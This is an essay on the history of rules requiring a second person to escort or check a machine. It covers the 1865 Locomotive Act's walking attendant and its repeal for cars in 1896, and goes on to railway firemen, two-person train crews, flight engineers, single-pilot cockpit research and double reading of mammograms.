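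Members had some excuse in 1878, because they had debated the attendant in detail five weeks earlier. Other renewals may have been debated more closely, but there is little sign of it. An index of Hansard debates that mention the 1865 Act lists discussions of continuance bills in 1897, 1902 and 1912, and a 1922 clause for temporarily continuing certain laws. It lists no discussions of continuance bills between the passing of the Act and the arrival of the motor car. However, the index misses the 1878 exchange, so it is only weak evidence that members did not discuss the other renewals.

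Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson, answering for the government in 1878, explained why ministers liked this arrangement. Passing a new law was so difficult, he said, that the government often thought it better to leave a provision in a continuance bill. He was defending the fishery inspectors, but his reason applied equally to the attendant.

The choice was also all or nothing, because the schedule continued the "whole Act". A member who wanted to remove the attendant by this route would have had to vote against the speed limits and the rule about lights as well. Because of section 33, the weight limits and wheel rules that Parliament had approved in 1878 would have gone too. Hardly anyone in the debates of the 1870s wanted engines on the roads with no rules at all. An annual vote on the attendant alone might have forced ministers to defend the requirement, but Parliament never held one.

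### "Any other than animal power"

The 1865 Act applied to every locomotive propelled "by Steam or any other than Animal Power" (quoted in Mental Floss). In 1865 this wording conveniently described traction engines, and its breadth presumably stopped makers from avoiding the Act by changing the fuel. Thirty years later the same wording also covered petrol and electric cars, whatever their size, weight or noise.

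The attendant requirement burdened cars far more than traction engines. A heavy engine already moved at about walking pace, so the attendant cost its owner little more than his wages, but a car that had to stay behind a man on foot lost most of its advantage over walking. In August 1895 the MP John Cumming Macdona told the Commons that Evelyn Ellis's petroleum car had carried four people 56 miles from Micheldever to Datchet in five and a half hours, or about ten miles an hour. At the legal limit of four miles an hour, the journey would have taken fourteen hours, and the attendant would have had to walk the whole way.

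Macdona described a journey made at more than twice the legal speed and offered it to the minister as a reason to repeal the Act. One member interrupted to ask whether the rules allowed advertising in the House's order book, but nobody in the exchange printed in Hansard remarked that the journey had been illegal.

Ministers already accepted that the Act covered too much. Hansard reports that in June 1895 George Shaw-Lefevre, then President of the Local Government Board, had introduced a one-clause bill to exempt vehicles not used for traction. He left office before it could pass. His successor, Henry Chaplin, promised Macdona only that he would consider the subject carefully.

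Meanwhile the police still enforced the Acts, at least against some drivers. *Breach of the Locomotive Act*, an April 1895 report in the Mexborough and Swinton Times, describes the case of Edward Morton, a traction engine driver whom a constable had found doing three and a half miles an hour in Doncaster, where the limit was two. Morton said it was a bank holiday and he was doing his best to get out of the town. The court fined him ten shillings and costs.

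In a popular story, another motorist mocked the flag. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) says, without giving a source, that Henry Hewetson, who sold German Benz cars in England, enraged the police by sending his small son out with an inch of red ribbon on a pencil. It says that Hewetson exploited the 1878 Act's failure to specify the flag's size, but that Act had removed the flag requirement, so the trick would have made sense only where a local byelaw still required one. The story may be true of such a place or a later embellishment. The member's 1877 remark about rags on sticks is better evidence that people treated the flag as a formality, because it comes from a debate when the flag was still compulsory.

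Walter Arnold's case is much better documented. Arnold imported Benz cars, and on 20 January 1896 he drove one through Paddock Wood in Kent. Motor Sport's *Red Flag*, which follows a contemporary Kent newspaper, says that a constable saw the car, with two people in it, from his cottage window and estimated its speed at eight miles an hour. He went after it and stopped it about half an hour later. He told Arnold that there should have been three people in charge, one of them walking in front, but he did not mention a flag. An article by the IET, a British engineering institution, says the law still required a flag, which is wrong for England after 1878.

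Arnold faced four charges at Tunbridge Wells. He did not have a crew of three with one person walking ahead, he had exceeded two miles an hour, his name and address were not on the car, and he had no licence from Kent County Council. According to the IET, his lawyer argued that such vehicles had not existed when Parliament passed the Act, and that the Local Government Board had admitted that the Act was not meant to cover them.

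The car moved under its own power, with no animal pulling it, so the law's wording covered it. The magistrates therefore did not need to decide what Parliament had imagined in 1865. They said it was not for them to "inquire into future legislation" and that they felt they must convict.

The magistrates fined Arnold five shillings on the first charge and one shilling on each of the others, although the 1865 Act allowed up to £10 for speeding alone. Costs came to more than £3, though Motor Sport and the IET give slightly different figures. The small fines suggest the magistrates did not think he had done much harm.

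## Why the rule was lifted for cars in 1896, and what replaced it

George Shaw-Lefevre's bill to free cars from the Acts had already lapsed with the fall of the Liberal government when magistrates fined Walter Arnold in January 1896. According to Hansard, Shaw-Lefevre had told MPs when he introduced the bill that carriages driven by petroleum, steam and electricity were already running in Paris, and that a petroleum carriage had won a trial run between Paris and Bordeaux at 15 miles an hour. The Conservatives brought in a longer bill in spring 1896. Lord Harris, who introduced it in the Lords, called it a "legacy from the late Government" and said both governments had come under pressure to act.

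### Who wanted the change

Much of the pressure came from people who hoped to make money from cars. Frederick Simms held the British rights to the engine patents of the German engineer Gottlieb Daimler. Those rights were worth little while cars had to keep to walking pace. Harry Lawson, a London company promoter, floated the British Motor Syndicate in July 1895 and formed the Daimler Motor Company in 1896 to buy Simms's business. Because Lawson sold shares, he could profit from the expectation of a new law. In February 1896, six months before Parliament changed the law, he drew nearly 1,700 people to a promotional event at the Imperial Institute in London. Evelyn Ellis took the Prince of Wales for a drive there at about the same time. The prince complained that the speed frightened him but later agreed to be patron of a motor show.

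*The Autocar*, a magazine edited by Henry Sturmey, first appeared in November 1895. It reported on the French car industry and publicised the campaigners' events, and it would sell more copies if more people drove.

Sir David Salomons, the mayor of Tunbridge Wells, had less to gain. He was a wealthy enthusiast who advised officials on how to change the law. In October 1895 he held a car exhibition at the local showground, found the grass too soft, and led the cars onto the public road. According to a later, admiring account, not one horse looked up. This was one afternoon in one town, but it did at least test how horses reacted to cars with nobody walking in front.

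Other campaigners tried to get into court. Ellis drove around England hoping to be prosecuted, but never was. John Henry Knight, who had built his own small car, did get to court, and magistrates at Farnham fined him and his driver a few shillings each in October 1895.

In 1865 the engine owners had accepted the attendant in exchange for being allowed to travel by day. Car owners gained nothing from that bargain, because a car limited to four miles an hour was hardly worth having at any time of day.

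### The minister's case and the objections

Harris told the Lords that the courts had applied the word "locomotive" to any vehicle not moved by a man's legs or a horse's. Even a motor tricycle needed three attendants, he said, one of them walking 40 yards ahead with a flag. Henry Chaplin, the minister responsible, opened the Commons debate on 30 June. He put the distance at 20 yards and described the man as "waving a red flag". Chaplin had the distance right, but both ministers were wrong about the flag, which had not been a national requirement in England since 1878.

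Chaplin's argument, as Hansard reports it, was economic. He said that England had fallen behind France and America and that foreigners held the main patents. He expected cars to create a large trade and many jobs, as bicycles had, and to let farmers send produce to market more cheaply. He did not discuss accidents or frightened horses. The closest thing to evidence of safety came from Anthony Mundella, a former Liberal minister, who had watched cars running in the south and west of France without accidents.

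The objectors said little about danger either. Several represented counties that paid for roads. One of them, Arthur Humphreys-Owen, calculated that a four-ton engine and car might carry another eight tons, and he doubted that a country road would survive many such loads. County authorities could also charge a locomotive's owner up to £10 for a licence, and the bill took this income away. One Irish member feared for horse breeding. Another, Dr Tanner, reported overhearing his cabman tell a policeman, "Don't let him vote for those blessed autos." Tanner also said that a car cost £250 and was bound to break down in a fortnight.

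Nobody in the debate argued for keeping a person in front of a car. Only Humphreys-Owen asked for anything like the old crew, and he wanted just a second person in charge of the larger machines.

Parliament met some of the complaints about money. Hansard records that the Lords preserved bridge tolls and road authorities' right to claim for extraordinary damage. The Commons voted by 125 to 30 for an extra yearly duty of two guineas on cars weighing over one ton and three guineas on those over two tons. An opponent pointed out that the government would share out the proceeds by the value of property in each district, so a district with a hundred cars and worn-out roads would get no more than an equally rich one with five cars.

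### Two tons, then four, then three

The bill exempted *light locomotives*, a class it defined mainly by weight, from the earlier Acts. But nobody knew which vehicles the class should include. Harris admitted, according to Hansard, that officials had drafted the bill "in the dark" because Britain had no experience of such vehicles.

The Acts were partly responsible for the lack of British evidence, because an escort requirement that makes a machine useless also prevents anyone from finding out whether it needs an escort. British officials had to rely on reports from countries without the rule.

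The weight limit was initially two tons unladen, which covered most vehicles in use on the Continent but excluded electric omnibuses. Harris thought this might be unfair. A London horse omnibus weighed 1¾ tons, and he suggested adding another 1½ tons for its two horses, since a motor vehicle's weight included its motor. The Lords raised the limit to four tons.

In the Commons, Henry Hobhouse asked for a two-ton limit again, so that experiments could begin on a small scale. He said that evidence had convinced a select committee on traction engines that engines of about ten tons often damaged country roads and bridges. A Commons committee then settled on three tons "as a compromise" and allowed a single trailer if it and the vehicle together weighed no more than four tons. Hugh Luttrell tried unsuccessfully to restore the four-ton limit.

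Weight was a sensible measure of the damage a vehicle might do to a road, but not of whether it would frighten a horse or run somebody over. A second condition dealt more directly with the original problem of frightened horses by requiring that a light locomotive be built to give off no smoke or visible vapour, except by accident. Harris relayed one motorist's fear of being fined for a puff no bigger than a cigarette's, and Luttrell objected that men and horses also gave off visible vapour. The condition stayed because experts had advised the committee that makers could meet it.

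### What did the attendant's work instead

The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* divided the old protections among pieces of equipment, a speed limit and a government department.

| Protection under the earlier Acts | Replacement for light locomotives |
|---|---|
| A person ahead to warn others (the job given him in 1865) | A bell or similar instrument giving "audible and sufficient warning" |
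| A limit of 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns | A limit of 14 mph, or less if the Local Government Board chose |
| A person to help horses past | Nothing in the Act itself |
| Lights fixed by statute | A lamp, with the details left to the Board |
| County byelaws on use | Board regulations, with counties keeping control of bridges |

Mundella had urged the House to keep details such as wheel widths and speeds out of the Act. He wanted everything "made elastic", so the rules could change as the invention developed. Luttrell had also called for elastic powers, since the measure was tentative, but a month later he proposed the clauses that put the bell and the speed limit in the Act.

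He had a good reason for wanting a speed limit. Without one, the police would have to rely on the offence of furious driving, which they judged largely by how hard the horse was working, and a car showed no such effort. Members then argued over the figure, as their predecessors had argued over sixty yards. The clause said fourteen miles an hour, the Central Chamber of Agriculture thought ten was enough, and Michael Flavin proposed twelve. According to Hansard, Captain Bethell warned that cars would become lighter and better, so the authorities should set the speed. In the end the Solicitor General suggested keeping fourteen as a maximum and letting the Board prescribe a lower limit.

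The Board could lower the speed limit, and did, to 12 miles an hour, but it could not raise the limit above 14 without a new Act, however much cars improved. Parliament passed one in 1903 that raised the maximum to 20.

The Board's other powers were wider. The Solicitor General told the House that nothing prevented the Board from making regulations similar to those in the old Acts. If cars had proved dangerous without an attendant, the Board could apparently have required one again, even in a single district, without waiting for Parliament. County councils had no such power. Bethell wanted to let them regulate cars on their own roads, but Chaplin replied that a car might cross three counties in a day. Another member recalled a traction engine owner who had passed through several counties and received six summonses under their different rules.

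Members were less successful in keeping a check on the Board. J. Parker Smith proposed that either House should have forty sitting days to ask for a regulation to be annulled. According to Hansard, Chaplin feared that manufacturers would have to wait until Parliament met again after the recess. He agreed only that the Board must lay its regulations before both Houses, where members could criticise them.

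The Act took effect on 14 November 1896. Lawson celebrated with a run of about thirty vehicles from London to Brighton.

### The attendant stays with the heavy engines

The 1896 Act exempted only light locomotives from the attendant rule. A traction engine was too heavy to qualify, so its owner still had to send somebody twenty yards ahead.

Traction engine owners had been asking for uniform byelaws since at least 1894, and a bill based on the select committee's report reached the Lords in June 1898. The Prime Minister, Lord Salisbury, asked whether its provision for four attendants was new. The Earl of Northbrook, in charge of the bill, did not know. According to Hansard, he replied a week later that the bill would reduce the number by one.

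The new law reduced the crew only for some engines. *The Law of Locomotives Article IL*, written by a barrister for a 1916 series in the trade magazine *Commercial Motor*, sets out the rule. Two people had to drive or attend the engine, a third had to accompany it and help anyone in charge of a horse, and a fourth had to look after the wagons if there were more than three. The old law required the fourth person for more than two wagons, so an owner now saved a man's wages if he pulled exactly three. He also saved a man's wages if he ran a steamroller, which no longer needed the person who helped with horses. Most other engines still had a crew of three.

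The bigger change was that the third person no longer had to keep any distance ahead of the engine, only to "accompany" it. The Commons had voted for much the same thing in July 1878, before Parliament changed its mind. The requirement for a walking attendant thus lasted 33 years for heavy engines, two years longer than for cars.

The *Locomotives Act 1898* also met George Hunt's 1865 objection to fining owners for their employees' neglect. An owner could now escape the fine by proving that he had taken proper care and that the employee had broken the law without his knowledge. The court then convicted the employee.

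Having two sets of rules on the same roads could cause confusion. Pack's *Hansard gems* recounts that in 1902 the MP Patrick O'Brien jokingly suggested that a steamroller should precede every car and a man with a red flag should precede every steamroller. The weight limit for the exempt class also rose from three tons to five. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Heavy Motorcars I* goes through two Acts to explain why drivers of heavier motor lorries did not come under the rules of 1898.

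### From horses to brakes

By 1930 there were far fewer horses on the roads, and the *Road Traffic Act 1930* no longer required someone to help with them. It still required a crew of two for the heaviest vehicles, which it divided into "heavy locomotives" and "light locomotives". Neither term referred to cars. The Act also required an attendant when a vehicle pulled a trailer, even if the vehicle was an ordinary lorry.

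MPs objected to the trailer rule while it was still a bill. Colonel Howard-Bury told the Commons that one-man tractors hauled 70,000 quarters of beef and 100,000 lamb and mutton carcasses from the London docks to Smithfield market every week. He said the tractors had no seat for a second man, whose wages would raise the cost of moving meat. Another member asked whether a family touring Devon would have to put somebody in the caravan. Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Transport, answered that he would have the power to vary the requirement by regulation for any class of vehicle. Hansard reports that he promised to grant exemptions only where the case was sound.

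This was closer to what Mundella had asked for, because the minister could loosen the rule as well as tighten it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Report on the Consolidation of Certain Enactments Relating to Road Traffic* (1988) describes how the rule was then loosened. Early trailers had their own brakes, unconnected to the towing vehicle, so somebody had to work them. Better braking systems appeared after 1945, and the Department of Transport exempted one class of vehicle after another. By 1988 the exemptions covered nearly every vehicle on the road.

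The trailer attendant rule is a rare example of an escort requirement that shrank as the technology changed. This worked because the attendant had the definite job of operating the brakes, and the department could tell from a vehicle's design whether anyone still had to do it. But the power to make exemptions did not oblige anyone to consider whether the remaining rule was worth keeping. Parliament re-enacted the rule in 1972, and in 1977 a recovery vehicle operator was still asking Commercial Motor how many attendants he needed to tow a breakdown.

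Parliament finally repealed the rule in the *Road Traffic (Consequential Provisions) Act 1988*, as "no longer of practical utility". The Law Commissions, which recommended the repeal, had traced the rule back only to 1930 and attributed it to trailer brakes. Brakes explain the trailer attendant, but the Commissions apparently did not know that the requirement for two people on the engine itself dates from 1861.

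### Safety after the attendant

We cannot tell from national figures how the 1896 change affected accidents, because the official road casualty series begins in 1926. The best-known early victim, Bridget Driscoll, died on 17 August 1896, when a demonstration car hit her in the grounds of the Crystal Palace in London. The 1896 Act had received royal assent three days earlier but was not yet in force.

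Official figures show 4,886 deaths on British roads in 1926 and more than 7,000 in 1930, when there were about 2.3 million motor vehicles, or roughly one death a year for every 300 vehicles. A person walking in front of each car would have prevented most of these deaths, but only by making the cars useless. The figures are a stronger argument against what Parliament put in the attendant's place than against removing the attendant. The 1865 rule dealt with frightened horses, but by 1930 the main danger was a collision at a speed no traction engine could reach, which a bell did little to prevent.

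Parliament added other protections slowly. The *Motor Car Act 1903* made it an offence to drive recklessly, negligently or dangerously, taking into account "all the circumstances of the case", including the road and its traffic. Unlike a fixed distance or speed, this offence let a court judge each road separately, but only after the driver had done something wrong. The Act also required drivers to stop after an accident, according to Commercial Motor's *75 years of road traffic law*, and it introduced number plates and driving licences, which drivers could get without a test.

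The 1930 Act abolished the general speed limit for cars and made drivers insure against injuring other people. In 1865 Mr Warner had preferred the owner's liability to a lookout as a form of protection. Compulsory insurance strengthened that protection by making it likely that an injured person would be paid. In 1934 Parliament brought back a speed limit, 30 miles an hour in built-up areas. It also required new drivers to pass a test, 38 years after the requirement for cars to have an attendant was removed.

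### Did the Acts hold back the British car?

Ministers thought the law had held back car manufacturing in Britain. Harris told the Lords in March 1896 that it prevented the use "and consequently the manufacture" of light locomotives, according to Hansard. The dates are consistent with this view. Carl Benz patented his car in Germany in 1886, and the French firms Panhard et Levassor and Peugeot were selling petrol cars by 1891. Daimler's Coventry factory produced its first cars in 1897, within months of the Act.

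Edward Butler, who built a petrol tricycle in London in the late 1880s, wrote to a magazine in 1890 that he had given up developing it because the authorities would not allow it on the roads. Other inventors may have given up without saying so publicly, or never started.

The attendant accounted for only part of the harm the law did. Removing him and raising the speed limits would each have been little use alone, because the existing limits kept a car to four miles an hour and the attendant kept it behind a man on foot. Mundella mentioned another obstacle, the rules on selling and using petroleum spirit, which he thought needed changing even if nobody used it to drive a car.

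The law explains Britain's later position in car manufacturing less convincingly. By commonly cited estimates, France built about 30,000 cars in 1903, Britain about 9,000 and Germany about 7,000. Germany had invented the petrol car and had no British-style attendant rule, yet Britain overtook it within seven years of the 1896 Act, with a speed limit of 12 miles an hour for most of that time. If the Acts had done lasting harm, Britain should have been behind Germany as well as France. France's lead must have owed a good deal to other things, such as an early start, rich customers in Paris and publicity from road races.

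The evidence from patents and money is mixed. Chaplin was right that foreigners held the important patents, but the Acts did not stop a British engineer from designing a light petrol engine in a workshop, and the Germans had done so first. Lawson's share sales showed that capital was available before the law changed. He spent much of it on patents, hoping to charge other British makers a royalty, which would not have helped those makers. At Tanner's price of £250, few people could have afforded a car even without the Acts.

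Britain probably lost about five years of commercial motoring to the Acts, from the first French sales in 1891 to November 1896, along with whatever Butler and others like him might have built. That was a lot to lose for an attendant requirement that nobody in Parliament would defend by the end.

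## Train firemen, flight engineers and second mammogram readers

Britain's trailer attendant became unnecessary when trailers got better brakes. Similarly, American railways had less need for firemen once they replaced steam locomotives with diesels, mostly between the 1930s and the 1950s. On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire, kept water in the boiler and watched for signals on his side of the track. A diesel has no fire to feed, but in 1937 the firemen's union persuaded the railways to carry a fireman on almost every diesel, apart from small ones used for shunting.

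The union argued that a fireman made trains safer because he could look out for signals and obstructions, check the engines while the train was moving, and take over if the engineer, or driver, fell ill. The railways replied that a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train and could keep a lookout just as well. They called the fireman's job "featherbedding", meaning paid work that nobody needed.

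In 1962 a presidential commission largely agreed with the railways. It found that freight and shunting diesels could run safely without firemen, but recommended keeping them on passenger trains. The unions rejected this, and in August 1963 Congress prevented a national strike by sending the dispute to compulsory arbitration. That November the arbitrators let the railways abolish nine in ten firemen's posts in freight and shunting service. Local union officials, who knew the lines, could choose which tenth to keep, so the second person stayed where they thought he was most useful, or at least where they most wanted him.

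The award dealt separately with the men's livelihoods. Firemen with ten years' service kept their right to a job, while the railways could dismiss those with less than two years' service if they gave them severance pay. This was more honest than defending every post as a safety measure, and it let the railways stop filling posts without dismissing experienced men. A national agreement in 1972 let most of the remaining posts disappear as people left.

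State laws were harder to remove. Several states had "full-crew" laws that fixed the number of people on a train. Arkansas had required a fireman on long freight trains since 1907, when all of them ran on steam, and its law also covered diesels. The Supreme Court held in 1966 that the federal arbitration did not override such laws. In 1968 it upheld the Arkansas laws, reversing a lower court that had found they did little for safety. The justices said that the evidence conflicted and that weighing it was the legislature's job, so the laws could stand without proof that firemen still prevented accidents.

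### The second person on a freight train

American train crews kept shrinking, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit appeals court on the latest crew rule. In a two-person crew, the engineer drives, and the conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

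The present argument about the conductor began in earnest in July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people. The engineer had parked the train for the night without setting enough hand brakes, and it rolled into the town with nobody on board. Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

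The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe. An appeal court struck down the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the FRA had not addressed the safety concerns people raised. The FRA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, issued in April 2024, requires at least two crew members on most trains but lets a railway apply to use one.

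Small and medium-sized railways can start one-person trains by notifying the FRA and adopting safety rules, provided the trains do not carry hazardous materials. They can also continue one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, even with hazardous materials. The largest railways need approval. To get it, they must submit a detailed risk assessment, which the FRA publishes for comment, and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer than" one with two people. If approved, they must submit safety data every year.

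The rail unions supported the rule. Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)* quotes the president of SMART-TD, which represents train crews, calling the rule "historic for SMART-TD members and all rail labor". He welcomed it as protection for both the public and the workforce. More than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 comments the FRA received were in favour, but the commenters were self-selected, and a union can ask its members to write.

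Some of the comments described what a second person does. One former engineer had sounded his horn and bell at a small child on the track without effect, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention. This is about as close as a modern railway comes to the flag carrier's job in 1865. Others described conductors opening a road crossing blocked by a stopped train so that an ambulance could get through. A firefighters' union worried that a lone crew member might not be able to tell rescuers what the train was carrying.

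These accounts show that a second person can be useful, but they don't show how often. The FRA also cited research on the mental demands of the work, the increasing length of freight trains (nearly three miles in some cases) and the limits of positive train control, a system that can automatically stop a train before certain kinds of collision or derailment. The agency listed eight safety functions that conductors perform and the system does not.

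It also pointed out that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. The increase might justify caution about changing how trains run, but most trains in those years had at least two people on board, so it doesn't show that trains with one person have more accidents. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the dissenting judge similarly objected that the agency had not linked these accidents to crew size.

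The railways' main argument was that the FRA had "no data suggesting that one-person crews are less safe". The majority replied that the railways had not produced evidence that crew size made no difference either. Both sides could be right, because serious accidents are rare and relatively few trains run with one person. A proper comparison would have to account for how many miles each arrangement had run and on what kind of railway. A good safety record for one-person trains on quiet branch lines wouldn't show that one person could safely run a three-mile train full of chemicals.

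FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that the railways also argued that the agency had not fully counted the savings they would lose and had given a higher estimate for the earlier version of the rule.

The court rejected the challenge by two votes to one on 11 August 2026, leaving the rule in force. The judges asked whether the agency had considered the evidence and explained itself reasonably. As in 1968, they did not decide whether the second person was necessary. They quoted an earlier opinion that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". The engineers' union, BLET, credited the Trump administration with defending a rule made under President Biden. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argued that one-person crews had been operating safely and that no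 substantial data supported the requirement.

Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. In 2019 the FRA treated the lack of data as a reason not to require a second person, but in 2024 it required the railways to prove that they could do without one. A large railway that has never run one-person trains has no record of its own to offer. British motorists had much the same problem before 1896. The exceptions for smaller railways and the annual reports from approved operations should provide some evidence, but it will arrive slowly and may not come from the trains that worry people most.

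### From the flight engineer to the two-pilot cockpit

People had the same argument about airliner crews earlier and with better data. *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations* notes that two pilots now do the work that took five crew members in the jet airliners of the 1950s. The flight engineer was the last of the other three to be removed. He sat behind the pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and other systems, and on early long-distance routes he also repaired the aircraft at remote airfields.

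By 1947 the American airlines said that domestic flights no longer needed any of this work. The pilots' and flight engineers' unions replied that air traffic was increasing and that four-engined aircraft had become complicated. In 1948 the regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The rule was easy to check, but weight is an even poorer guide to a crew's workload than it was to the danger of a car in 1896. When the first big jets arrived in 1958, the American versions needed three people in the cockpit, while military and foreign operators could fly theirs with two.

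Pilots and flight engineers both claimed the third seat, and in 1961 federal mediators settled the dispute in the pilots' favour. In 1965 the regulators replaced the weight rule with a test of whether the proposed crew could handle the workload. Two years later they approved the Boeing 737 for a crew of two. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the US pilots' union ALPA, says Boeing required three people in the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. The official chronology says the aircraft was certified for two and that federal arbitrators then required a third at United Airlines in 1970, a decision that influenced several other airlines. In 1971 an arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two because it flew in good weather and light traffic.

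The pilots' union objected again in 1980, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, to fly with two pilots. An agreement in March 1981 averted a walkout and led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. The task force's three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an air force general.

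*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) sets out the case for a three-person crew fairly fully. The third person could look out for other aircraft, catch mistakes, deal with distractions and help if a pilot collapsed. The manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left him so little to do that he could become bored and distract the pilots. The task force thought both sides were sincere about safety, though each had money at stake. It also noticed that pilots used to flying in crews of two thought this was safe, while those used to three tended to doubt it.

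Unlike the railways, the airlines had a lot of experience with both arrangements. The task force collected 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had identified a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
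| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference, and it favors two-person cockpit crews. But much of that difference came from passengers and crew hurt by turbulence in Boeing 747s, which a smaller cockpit crew would not have prevented. The crew-related rates favor different crew sizes depending on whether one counts departures or hours, because the aircraft with three-person cockpit crews flew longer trips. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports, but it concluded only that the records were statistically indistinguishable.

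Some other evidence supported the unions. When three-person crews reported near-collisions in which somebody saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37% of cases. Two-person crews also reported more deviations from their assigned altitude. But these reports were voluntary and unverified. Three-person crews reported more near-collisions per departure, perhaps partly because the third person noticed aircraft that two pilots would have missed.

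The third person did less well as a checker in a study of approach and landing accidents, having warned the pilot about departing from the correct flight path in only two of 12 accidents with three-person crews. The study covered only accidents, so it left out any flights on which a warning had prevented one. It still showed that having somebody there to catch mistakes did not guarantee they would be caught.

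The FAA had relied on workload tests to approve the DC-9-80. The manufacturer listed the tasks in each phase of flight and compared the time they took with the time available. Company and FAA pilots then flew the aircraft on realistic airline routes, with simulated equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated, and rated how hard they had worked. The union objected that counting physical tasks missed mental effort and that averages hid the busiest moments. It wanted the same flights repeated in a simulator with two-person and three-person crews.

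McLucas and colleagues accepted some of the criticism but rejected the comparison because they thought differences in training, procedures and personality would outweigh any effect of crew size. They recommended better workload tests and fewer distractions for crews of any size. They unanimously concluded that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that safety would not justify adding a third person. They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767.

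They went further than their data when they concluded, from the absence of a clear difference, that aircraft with two-person crews were "at least as safe". With so few accidents, a small disadvantage could have gone unnoticed. But two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, so a large disadvantage would have been hard to miss. Manufacturers then designed their new airliners for two pilots, and flight engineers gradually disappeared as airlines retired the older aircraft. ALPA now describes the two-person crew as rigorously tested and proven safe, and opposes any smaller crew.

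### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have since asked European regulators to consider a further cut in crew size. Their proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, would keep two pilots on an airliner but let one sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting, and the change would let airlines carry fewer.

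European rules require two pilots for any commercial jet and for other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. One pilot may already nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined whether breaks of two hours or more could be as safe as present practice. They drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in full-size simulators. In one set of experiments, in September 2024, pilots flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich and dealt with both ordinary flights and equipment failures, according to a summary by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

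Waking the second pilot was complicated. Earlier research suggested allowing up to 35 minutes for grogginess after sleep. When something went wrong in the simulator, most pilots found it hard to wait for the recovery period to end, and some called a fixed period unrealistic. It was especially hard to imagine a captain waiting while the other pilot dealt with an emergency. Crews also had trouble working as a team again after one of them had been out of touch with the flight.

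A system that detected when the lone pilot had collapsed, or one that briefed the returning pilot, might solve some of these problems. But Rutten and colleagues repeatedly say they could not judge such systems because the manufacturers had not given them the details.

EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The main difficulties were fatigue, grogginess after sleep, detecting incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking between pilots, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. Having only one pilot for the whole flight would raise all the same problems, and there would be no second pilot to wake. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported in June that the agency wanted more research and new technology before it would recommend going ahead.

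The pilots' unions had campaigned for this result. The magazine FLYER reported the European Cockpit Association's view that single-pilot airliners had stalled, at least for now. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announces that the federation has since joined the campaign, bringing in cabin crew and air traffic controllers. The unions' members have jobs to protect, but that does not affect the simulator results.

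The European test was harder to pass than the American one of 1981. The American task force had years of flights with each crew size to compare, and it treated the lack of a clear difference as support for the smaller crew. EASA had no airline experience with the proposed arrangement, and it required supporters of smaller crews to show that safety would not suffer.

EASA also has a sensible plan for getting better evidence: it wants manufacturers to introduce new cockpit systems on flights that still have two pilots, and to show from experience there that the systems improve safety. If a device for detecting an unconscious pilot often gives false alarms, or misses a pilot who has fallen asleep, airlines can find out while a second pilot is still there and awake. These flights can't fully show how a pilot behaves when left alone for two hours, though, so somebody would eventually have to try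 it.

A regulator can also bring back the requirement for a second pilot. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew permission for some older Cessna Citation business jets to fly with one pilot. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemption had lasted 40 years and that the change affects about 1,250 aircraft. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules attached to the exemption (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Two operators' groups questioned the decision and asked to see the data behind it (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Their request is fair, because better enforcement might have been enough if the problem was pilots ignoring the rules, but not if even compliant flights were too dangerous.

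### The second radiologist

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The second looks for cancers that the first missed. If they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, they discuss the case or ask another colleague. The system works, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time, most of it on healthy women. Of every thousand women screened, typically about five have a cancer that the radiologists can find.

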